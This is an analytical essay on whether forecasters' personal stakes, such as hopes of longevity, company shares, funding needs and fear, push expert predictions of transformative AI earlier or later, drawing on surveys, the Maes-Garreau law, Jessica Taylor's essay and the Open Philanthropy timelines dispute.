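# Do personal stakes bias expert predictions about when transformative AI arrives?

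## How a personal stake could move a forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since the 1950s, people have published guesses about when machines will reach human ability, and governments, investors and research funders now plan around such guesses. There is no established method for making them. Most rely on the judgement of people who know the field well, and those people usually work in it, have a financial stake in it, or have built a career on warning about it.

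As in medicine and finance, some people suspect that what forecasters stand to gain or lose shifts the dates they give. Critics suspect that people who give early dates are trying to sell something or hoping AI will save them from old age, and that researchers who give late dates are protecting their life's work or avoiding a frightening possibility. Testing either suspicion first requires defining the event being forecast, because people who seem to disagree about a date are often predicting different events.

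### Which event, and which year

A *timeline* is a person's forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, usually the year by which they give it a 50% chance. The *horizon* is the number of years between making a prediction and the date predicted, so someone who names 2036 in 2026 has a horizon of ten years. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, points out that one person's prediction may be the year when arrival becomes more likely than not, and another's the year when it seems almost certain. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore give very different dates.

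Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the term "transformative AI" to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. The term describes AI by its effects on the world, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the ability to match or beat skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. The two may arrive years apart. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, and that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

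The largest surveys of AI researchers use a third term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to think about feasibility and not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same label for machines that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. Any difference between the two surveys' HLMI dates therefore reflects the change in definition as well as any change in opinion.

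Newer forecasts add milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human team in the world without AI. Its higher bar, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a commercial system that outperforms highly ranked professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost.

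### How far the forecasts spread

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, same survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
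| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Question wording explains a good deal of this. "Full automation of labour" in the Grace survey means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That sounds close to HLMI, yet its 50% date falls 69 years later, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. They also randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. Respondents who named the year when HLMI would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. In the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, only 10% of respondents thought they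 disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about timing. The survey is also three years old, and its HLMI date was 13 years earlier than the one estimated just a year before.

But wording cannot explain everything. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the same SAR milestone as the AI Futures Project and gives it a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. The project's own view also changed fast. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' timelines had barely moved, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected SAR soonest, gave it a 50% chance before 2029. By November every author expected it in 2027. The biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the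 current acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance.

The authors' personal circumstances presumably changed little over those three months, so a personal stake is a poor explanation for the jump. If new evidence can move a forecast by more than a year that quickly, and a change of phrasing can double the predicted time until transformative AI arrives, a shift of two or three years caused by a personal stake will be hard to detect.

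### What forecasters stand to gain or lose

A personal stake is anything the forecaster stands to gain or lose from the event, or from being seen to predict it. Survival is the most personal example. Someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure the diseases of ageing has a strong interest in whether it comes in 2040 or 2090, and a stronger one at seventy than at twenty-five.

Financial stakes are easier to document. Staff at AI companies hold shares and draw salaries that depend on what investors expect. Sarma and colleagues put the big technology firms' yearly spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion. They observe that the firms that invest most are often those that make the boldest claims about timing, so the spending does not independently confirm the claims. Financial stakes can also push a forecast later, for anyone whose skills would lose value once a machine has them.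 Research funding can push forecasts in either direction too. A grant for building AI, or for making it safe, is easier to justify if transformative AI looks close, while a scientist with a rival approach benefits if funders think the current one will stall.

Experts' reputations are tied to what they have already said publicly about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who has published an early date would like to be proved right, and someone who has mocked early dates would rather not back down. A near date can also embarrass the forecaster during their career, which a distant date usually can't.

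Fear could also move a forecast, in either direction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. For them, an early arrival might be terrible news. Wishful thinking would then push their dates later, whereas alarm, or the wish to make others act, could push them earlier. AI researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress, so it is a mistake to treat them as a bloc that wants AGI soon. When asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower than at present, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

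Knowing that forecasters have a stake does not reveal the direction of any bias, as the AI Futures Project shows. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kokotajlo wrote of feeling fear, sadness and anger at the new forecast. They presumably hope transformative AI arrives later than 2027, which could push their forecasts later. But an early date strengthens the argument for a pause, and the group made its name with a scenario that has 2027 in the title, so they could also gain from predicting an early date.

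### From stake to date

Suppose a survey finds that people who would gain from early AGI also predict it earlier. At least five processes could produce that correlation.

One way a personal stake could move a forecast is by distorting what the expert sincerely believes. Psychologists call the tendency to give an outcome a higher probability because one wants it *desirability bias*, or wishful thinking. If this bias is at work, experts' dates should shift toward what they want even in an anonymous survey, and experts should act on those dates, for example by saving less for old age. The cleanest test is to assign the stake at random. Experimenters promise half the participants a payment if an event occurs, then compare the probabilities that the two halves give. Nobody can randomly assign a hope of immortality or a block of Anthropic shares, so the next best test for AI forecasts is to follow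 individuals as their stakes change. Researchers could check whether someone who joins a laboratory, sells shares or receives a grave diagnosis changes their date more than comparable colleagues do over the same months. The comparison with colleagues helps separate the effect of the stake from the effect of news that everyone reads.

In *strategic reporting*, a forecaster states a date they don't believe because it benefits them. The telltale sign is one person giving different dates to different audiences, such as an early one to investors and a later one in confidence. Proper scoring rules, which score probabilities so that forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs, should pull strategic answers back towards those beliefs while leaving sincere errors largely in place. But a score that arrives in 2047 gives a forecaster little incentive compared with a funding round next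 spring. Prediction markets have the same delay, and Sarma and colleagues add that people with interests in AI companies may have reason to distort prices in thinly traded markets to shape the public story.

Strategic reporting can also affect forecasters who have no stake of their own, because they may rely on evidence from people who do. Much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research comes from laboratory staff, who, according to Sarma and colleagues, have incentives to emphasise that contribution. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from such self-reports in one of their methods and caution that the reports may be too bullish. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data as well as interviewing staff, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version of METR's report omits the specific evidence for one important judgement, that faster growth in training compute does not explain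 the speed-up.

Selection could skew expert forecasts without distorting anyone's beliefs. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are already hopeful about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and that those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to specialise in AGI. The resulting gap in optimism should exist when people start the job and should not widen with salary or seniority. Detecting it would require surveying students before they choose a career and again afterwards, because a single survey could not show when the gap arose. In the MIRI dataset, a collection of public statements made since 1950 about AI's future, the median AGI researcher is about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers, but AI Impacts concedes that expertise, wishful thinking or self-serving bias could also explain the gap.

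AI Impacts treats the gap between groups as a probable upper limit on the bias from selection. But the selection effect could be larger than the gap if what insiders learn on the job pushes their predicted dates later, because that would offset part of the optimism they arrived with.

Sorting people into jobs by optimism distorts the overall picture if some groups are heard out of proportion to their size, and in practice some are heard far more than their share. Of the 41 statements since 2000 that AI Impacts counted in the dataset, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a similar tilt. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents came from an AGI conference, and that this group was also the most eager to take part.

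Publication also selects for early forecasts, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why. Surprising opinions make better books, and a danger ten years off worries people more than one a century off. Some of this selection comes from how predictions are recorded. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and an earlier version of the MIRI dataset listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. Similarly, if ten authors write about life in 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, while the rest will write about something else and won't be recorded as having predicted a later date.

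To measure this filter, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and very roughly estimated that the survey medians were less than a decade later. Strategic reporting would produce the same gap, though, because most surveys are anonymous. Comparing each quoted expert's public and private forecasts would help distinguish the two, since matching dates would point to selective quoting and later private dates would suggest that experts shade what they say in public. Surveys can also select for certain respondents, so Grace and colleagues paid participants and kept the invitation vague about the subject. Only 15% of those contacted replied, but just 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which is evidence against the idea that enthusiasts dominated the sample.

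The last possibility is that the belief causes the stake. Someone who concludes in 2020 that AGI is a decade away may therefore buy shares in chipmakers, join a laboratory or found a safety organisation. Dated records would then show that people made their forecasts before acquiring the stake and did not shift them afterwards. This resembles selection into a job, but it should also appear among people who hold the same job, because those who expect AGI soonest would keep their shares while colleagues sell. If people who never chose their stake, such as those who inherited shares, also give earlier dates, this cannot be the whole explanation for the link between stakes and forecasts.

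### Why a motive does not settle the date

Proving that a personal stake influenced a forecast in any of these ways would not show that the forecast is wrong. Whether machines can do a surgeon's work in 2040 depends on chips, data, algorithms and money, not on the forecaster's age or shares, so a person who badly wants AGI by 2035 may still be right about the date. Somebody also has a motive for almost every forecast, so if a motive were enough to refute one, nearly all of them would be refuted, including "never".

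A motive does bear on how much a bare statement should move a listener. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if AGI is near) ÷ P(statement if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. A disinterested expert would say "near" 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it is not, so hearing "near" from that expert raises the listener's probability to about 63%. An executive with shares would say "near" 95% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it is not, so hearing "near" from the executive raises the probability only to about 40%. A statement that serves the speaker's interest is therefore weak evidence for its claim, not evidence against it. If the executive says "not near", against their own interest, the probability falls to about 5%, compared with about 10% if the disinterested expert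 says it. These figures are invented, and real ones would require knowing how the stake affects the forecast and how strongly, but the same asymmetry holds for any stake that makes an expert more willing to give one answer whether or not it is true.

This discount applies to testimony, and much less to arguments that readers can check. AI Impacts likewise limits its worry about optimistic experts to predictions that rest on personal judgement rather than explicit procedures. Lifland and colleagues set out their extrapolations step by step, so a sceptic can dispute the growth rates without asking what the team hopes for. But outside readers have to trust the evidence that METR left out of its public report, so they can reasonably ask who supplied it and what they had to gain.

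## The case that hopes and incentives make predicted dates too early

People suspected AI forecasters of wishful thinking well before AI companies were worth much. The early arguments were about death, and those about careers and money came later.

### Hoping to live long enough

In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at the Ars Electronica conference. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading their minds to computers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was in the audience and described the talk about ten years later in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints. According to Brooks, Maes collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find and plotted each predicted date against the year the predictor would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case.

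Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, made the story famous in 2007 with *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay on his website The Technium. He reports that Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data, so nobody can now check how many people she plotted, how she found them or how close the matches were. Kelly relies on Brooks for the chart itself, though Maes may have confirmed the story to him, since he quotes her on why she thought men wanted this kind of immortality more than women did.

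Hope of uploading could affect predicted AI dates because some people expect AI to provide it. Kelly reports that Maes's colleagues thought the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to invent uploading immediately, so they only had to stay alive until it arrived, a moment they called the Singularity. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, so hope should distort predictions of uploading or the Singularity much more than predictions of human-level AI. That seems right for most AI researchers. But someone who expects uploading within months of AI would predict nearly the same date for both, so hope could distort both predictions.

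Kelly combined Maes's observation with a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau, who thought people tend to predict that any technology that seems achievable will arrive within their own lifetime. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He stated his law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

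Kelly's law is much looser than the claim Brooks attributes to Maes. On her chart, a thirty-year-old in 1993 would have predicted uploading for about 2033 and a sixty-year-old for about 2003. Under Kelly's law, the thirty-year-old could name any year up to their death, so a young person who believes that technology moves fast will satisfy it without any fear of dying. Kelly's own evidence was also thin. He and a researcher gathered all the predictions of the Singularity they could find, and only half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, not "most" as his law requires, even on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100.

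Kelly also suggested an explanation other than hope, which is that people struggle to imagine the world after their own death and so place future events before it. He noticed that forecasters in 2007 expected several big changes around 2040, when most of the baby boomers would be dead, including China's economy overtaking America's and the world's population peaking. Neither change would save a baby boomer's life, so limited imagination explains those dates better than wishful thinking. Predictions about technologies that people dread could help separate the two explanations, because limited imagination should pull those dates into the forecaster's lifetime too, while hope should not.

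Doctorow (2007), in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, credits the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod with calling the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Damien Broderick, who had written a book about the Singularity, objected beneath the column that the idea came from the shape of an exponential graph, not from religion. He conceded that everything beyond the graph was guesswork, mixed with "desperate hope and deep, archaic dreads". The nickname describes a hopeful motive well, but a resemblance to religion is not evidence about how fast computers will improve.

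### A date that outlasts a career

Forecasters with no interest in immortality may still find some dates more comfortable than others. Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people in the 1940s often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date then receded by a year every year. He calls two decades a "sweet spot" for predicting radical change because it is close enough to get attention and far enough away that several unknown breakthroughs might have happened by then. A prediction of five or ten years is harder to defend, because most technologies that will matter that soon are already in limited use. Twenty years may also be roughly what remains of a typical forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment if the prediction fails.

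Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which analysed the MIRI dataset, describes a blunter version of this argument. In this version, predictors always say AI is fifteen to twenty-five years away so that they get credit for working on something relevant but retire before anyone can prove them wrong.

The incentive to say twenty years, if it exists, doesn't always make dates too early. Researchers would gain by saying twenty whether they privately expect AI in eighty years or in five, so the incentive makes dates earlier only among people whose real estimate is more than twenty years away. Much of the preference for twenty years could also be honest. Someone who knows that breakthroughs are missing, but has no idea how many, might settle on a couple of decades. Bostrom himself thinks AI took longer than expected mainly because the technical problems were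 harder than the pioneers foresaw.

The career argument also complicates any test of Maes's idea. Older researchers will retire sooner and can safely name nearer dates, so they might give shorter horizons even if none of them is thinking about death. But if the safe horizon is always about twenty years, age should make no difference, and a thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty should predict twenty years rather than fifty.

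Neither version explains why anyone in 2026 would predict AGI for 2027, since everyone will be able to check the prediction within months. Such an early date can benefit the forecaster only if the reward comes before the deadline.

### Jessica Taylor's "AI timelines scam"

Investment and grants do come before the deadline, and they are central to *The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taylor first argues that the head of an AI project who asks for a large sum has to convince funders that the project is worth it, which is easier if powerful AI seems achievable soon. People who predict near dates will therefore tend to raise more than equally able people who predict distant ones. This may happen even if everyone is sincere, because funders who pick the most exciting proposals will end up with the most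 optimistic applicants.

Fear of falling behind makes this worse. If one country or company seems close to a breakthrough, its rivals have a reason to start their own programmes, and the scientists who would run them have a reason to stress how close the competitor is. This happened in the 1980s, after Japan launched its Fifth-Generation Computer Systems Project. Bostrom notes that several other countries followed with large investments, and that the Japanese, American and European projects all failed to meet their objectives. In *The AGI Mythology* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, compares today's talk of AGI with the American programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The US government spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of anxiety about Japan.

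Experts who know better could correct inflated claims, but Taylor argues that they are punished for doing so. Her example is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Taylor looked at other researchers' attacks on Marcus on Twitter and found that their complaints did not imply that AGI was near. Some even implied the opposite. If researchers privately share a critic's doubts but punish the critic for voicing them, the public will hear less doubt than there is in the field. Some of the irritation, though, seems to have been about Marcus claiming credit for points that others had also made, rather than about his doubts.

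The last part of the argument is about secrecy. An organisation may say that AGI is coming soon but that it can't publish its reasons because they would help somebody build AGI even sooner. This could be true. Scientists who suspected in the 1930s that an atomic bomb was possible had good reason to keep quiet. But outsiders can't tell whether a secret argument is strong, so they have to judge the people making it, who benefit from being believed.

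Taylor uses "scam" to cover sincere bias as well as strategic reporting, because she thinks the incentives work in much the same way whether or not people are aware of them. That makes her argument harder to test, since the two leave different evidence. Her argument also depends on her view that the technical arguments for near AGI are unconvincing, which the essay does not try to refute. Taylor says she would have written something very different, or nothing, if they had convinced her. Her critics replied that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about the pressures towards distant dates.

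### Company leaders and their investors

The incentives that Taylor described have since become much larger. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected what company leaders were predicting in 2025:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term, which runs to January 2029.
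- Elon Musk had predicted an AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and was "100%" sure of one more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave only a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. But that scenario included AI that writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer on its own, so some of the disagreement is again about what people were asked to predict.

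*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that many academics regard the companies' forecasts as marketing. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI is central to attracting investment. Each new model needs more computing power than the last, and investors will keep paying for it as long as they believe a large reward is near.

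Kersting and the AI Now Institute both extend the charge of self-interest to warnings about AI. Kersting suggests that when company leaders describe AI as frighteningly dangerous, they are also presenting themselves as the only people who can be trusted to run it. If so, the warnings serve the company's interest and don't deserve the extra weight that statements against interest usually do. But if critics treat both promises and warnings as marketing, almost nothing a company could say would count against their theory. They would need to name a statement that an honest company would make and a self-interested one would not, such as a prediction of a later date just before a funding round.

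In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, above its original proposed range of $70 to $78 (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). Google, Nvidia and TSMC were among the cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before the public sale (Dina, *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). Nvidia designs AI chips and TSMC manufactures them, so if people expect rapid progress, both gain through chip orders as well as through their Anthropic shares.

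Mind Matters (2026) claimed in June that "hype and fraud" were increasing just before Anthropic and OpenAI went public, and gave the companies' large losses as a reason. The motive is plausible, because buyers pay for their shares long before they know whether a forecast was right. But Amodei gave the forecast of 2026 or 2027 at Davos in early 2025, almost two years before the sale, so the sale can hardly have prompted it, although Anthropic was already competing for investors' money. Anthropic also warned investors about safety risks, huge computing costs and fierce competition, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Comparing what each company tells investors about when AGI will arrive with what its leaders say in interviews would test the marketing charge better than counting bold statements.

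Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared in 2026 that AGI had already arrived. AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (2026), an angry blog post, points out that Huang linked the announcement to an OpenAI model trained on roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips. His conflict of interest is obvious, but it matters less than it would for a forecast, because anyone can look at what the model does and decide whether it meets their definition of AGI.

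People who have left AI companies might be expected to speak more freely, and at least one of them supports the critics' case. Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. According to Fortune (2025), he described this as "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. But some people with large stakes are sceptical too. Gizmodo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". A few famous people can't settle the matter either way, particularly as optimists are more likely to take jobs at these companies in the first place.

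### What the case predicts

Each of these arguments implies a pattern that researchers could look for in people's forecasts.

| Suggested cause | Pattern it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of escaping death | Dates cluster near the end of the forecaster's expected life, so each extra year of age shortens the horizon by about a year | Young and old forecasters give similar horizons |
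| Hope that AI will be good | People who expect AI to benefit society also expect it sooner | People who expect harm give equally early dates |
| A safe horizon | Predictions pile up 15 to 25 years ahead, in whatever decade people make them | Horizons vary widely, or shrink as AI improves |
| Funding and shares | Dates get earlier before funding rounds, and shareholders give earlier dates than colleagues with the same knowledge | Dates do not change with funding or shareholdings |
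| Punishment of critics | Researchers give later dates anonymously than they do under their own names | The same people give the same dates in both settings |

AI Impacts proposed testing whether people who are more optimistic about AI's effects also predict earlier dates. This test is useful because it covers hopes of every kind and doesn't require guessing when someone will die. However, it would not identify the cause of any correlation, because a person who thinks AI research is going well may for that reason expect AI to be both early and safe.

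Even if all five patterns turned up, the early dates could still be right, since a motive does not make a forecast wrong. To support the full claim, critics need to show that predictions whose deadlines have passed gave dates that were too early, especially when the forecasters had something to gain.

Critics also need to estimate the size of the effect. Suppose employees with shares in an AI company predicted AGI for 2030, and equally well-informed colleagues without shares predicted it for 2032. That would be good evidence of bias, but the bias would account for only two of the twenty years between the shareholders' date and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050.

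## The case that stakes push dates later, or explain little

Some people who doubt that stakes make AI forecasts too early think stakes mostly push forecasts later. Others think stakes distort forecasts very little, because people who already expect AI soon choose to work on it.

### Reasons to sound cautious

AI research has gone through "AI winters", periods when funders lost interest after researchers had promised too much. Some readers of Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay on the pressures towards early dates thought she had overlooked them. One replied that most AI researchers held long timelines and associated short ones with hype, and that many, especially those who had already been through a winter, feared the field would lose credibility and funding if the bubble burst. The reply listed public statements that AGI was far away by four eminent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua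 Bengio and Rodney Brooks. The list doesn't show whether memories of a winter led them to say this.

If the AI winters did affect predictions, the need for money can push different people's dates in opposite directions. A start-up founder who has to raise money this year gains from predicting an early date, while a professor who will need grants for another thirty years has good reason not to promise anything that could visibly fail in ten.

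Companies can gain from late dates too. Another of Taylor's readers suggested that the most convenient position was to call AGI unrealistic or very distant while saying that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, would have profound uses. A company that says this can still tell customers that its products matter, and it avoids awkward questions about what happens if it builds something smarter than its staff. Regulators are less likely to restrict a danger that seems fifty years off. But this can't have been the strongest incentive at Anthropic or OpenAI by 2025, when their leaders were publicly predicting AGI within a few years.

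Secrecy may also have kept early dates out of the public record. Taylor distrusted people who said they had secret reasons to expect AGI soon, but some people kept the expectation secret too. One participant in a later dispute about the foundation Open Philanthropy recalled a confidential talk in 2018, given by about two people who worked closely with it. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this, because they feared outsiders would conclude that AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of an event they couldn't identify, so we can't tell from it how common such secrecy was. If it was common, public forecasts from those years gave later dates than well-informed people believed.

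### Dates that keep a danger distant

Predicting a late date can also spare the forecaster some distress. Bengio, who helped to develop deep learning, described how he changed his mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". He had read a draft of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of superhuman AI, and he followed the argument intellectually. But he kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" from the possibility of catastrophe. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. By August 2023 he expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

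Bengio thinks researchers find it painful to consider that their work might be greatly destructive, and that human nature leads them to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. But by his account, his forecast of a distant date came first and made it easy not to feel threatened. He does not say that the discomfort produced the forecast. He also wrote this after changing his mind, when his earlier calm may have looked more like evasion than it was.

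His account fits better with the idea that comfort makes people slow to revise their predictions when they should. An outsider could accept the new date without questioning the value of a career that began in 1986. But Bengio's research may have pushed him toward an earlier date. He had spent more than two years on a method that he hoped would give AI the deliberate reasoning it lacked, and he gives this as one reason for moving his estimate earlier. Researchers who believe in their own method have a motive to think the remaining gap is small.

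### Did Open Philanthropy reward moderate dates?

The most detailed accusation of pressure to predict late dates concerns a funder. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and probably controlled most of the money in AI safety. In 2020 it asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her median estimate was about thirty years away.

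Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accused Open Philanthropy of letting its beliefs about AI timing control its funding. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he recalls staff telling him in person that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly Cotra's view of timing. He invited insiders to show that people with shorter timelines had any real power over grants before ChatGPT. He suspected that the foundation selected researchers who agreed with it and that researchers also knew "implicitly where their bread is buttered", but he had no estimate of how much each contributed. Yudkowsky has a stake too, since MIRI had wanted the foundation's money. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of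 the signal a larger grant would send.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy, replied that a thirty-year median fairly described the foundation's view in 2020. But when he once asked a staff member for their view on a question, they refused to give it because they didn't want grantees to fit their opinions to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating. He thought other people deferred to Open Philanthropy more for its reputation for good thinking than for its money. Withholding views can't have worked very well for timelines, however, because anyone could read Cotra's report.

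Shah and another respondent, Buck Shlegeris, also argued that the foundation's median forecast had little effect on which technical research it funded. Many of its staff thought their work would make the most difference if AI came soon, so they concentrated on that case even if they considered it unlikely. Shlegeris pointed to a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI work, that his belief in a more than 10% chance of transformative AI before 2036 was important to how highly he ranked the cause.

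Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky by citing his own 2021 forecast, which gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. By the time he replied, he put the chance of it arriving by about 2031 above 50%. He accepted that his old dates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he knew of very few people who had made equally specific predictions that looked better in retrospect, and named Daniel Kokotajlo as one.

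Two months after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy also published a forecast by its researcher Tom Davidson with considerably shorter timelines. A cynic could suspect the foundation of holding it back until early dates became respectable, but an engineer who worked on the report replied that its basic argument existed by December 2021, that Davidson then spent a year on feedback and checks, and that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT came out. This makes it less likely that the foundation suppressed the forecast, since it was already paying for the work when early dates were unfashionable.

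Cotra's date now looks too late to most people in the field, and there is a technical explanation. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces the error mainly to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The real improvement was about 200%. When the analyst John Crox put measured figures into Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She also deliberately assumed slower progress than her sources had measured, because those measurements came from unusually narrow tasks.

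A technical error doesn't rule out a motive, because someone who would be more comfortable with a moderate answer could easily lean that way when choosing an uncertain number. But Cotra explained her adjustment and expected many readers to change it. Kokotajlo changed her inputs and recalled getting a median of around 2030 from the same model. He thought the model had shifted his intuitions more than his intuitions had shaped the inputs, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

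So both sides agree that the foundation's typical date was about thirty years away. Yudkowsky's further claim, that its money changed other people's forecasts, has much less evidence. He offers no example of a researcher who changed a forecast to suit the foundation. The best evidence would be dated, private forecasts that applicants made before and after they asked for money.

### People who expect AI soon go to work on it

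Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, observes that industry insiders typically expect far faster progress than outsiders. It contrasts Dario Amodei's forecast of two or three years with the economist William Nordhaus's view that more than a hundred years might remain. On the selection view, people who already expect fast progress are more likely to join the industry, so much of the gap exists before anyone receives a salary or shares.

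Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers expect AI within ten years, and that 40% of those 300 join AI companies, compared with only 10% of the other 700.

| | Join AI companies | Stay outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI within ten years | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Expect it later | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Share who expect it within ten years | 63% | 22% | 30% |

Company staff are now nearly three times as likely as outsiders to expect AI within ten years, although nobody has changed their mind. The odds of finding the early view inside a company are the odds among all researchers multiplied by how much likelier early believers are to join:

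3/7 × 40%/10% = 12/7, or 63%

If journalists then quote insiders and outsiders equally often, about 43% of the researchers they quote will expect transformative AI within ten years, compared with 30% of the profession.

Now suppose 20 of the 70 sceptics who joined companies adopt the early view because they own shares. The proportion of early believers among company staff rises from 63% to 74%. But 74% could also appear without any bias, if early believers were about six and a half times as likely as sceptics to join, instead of four times. A single survey of company staff can't distinguish between these two explanations.

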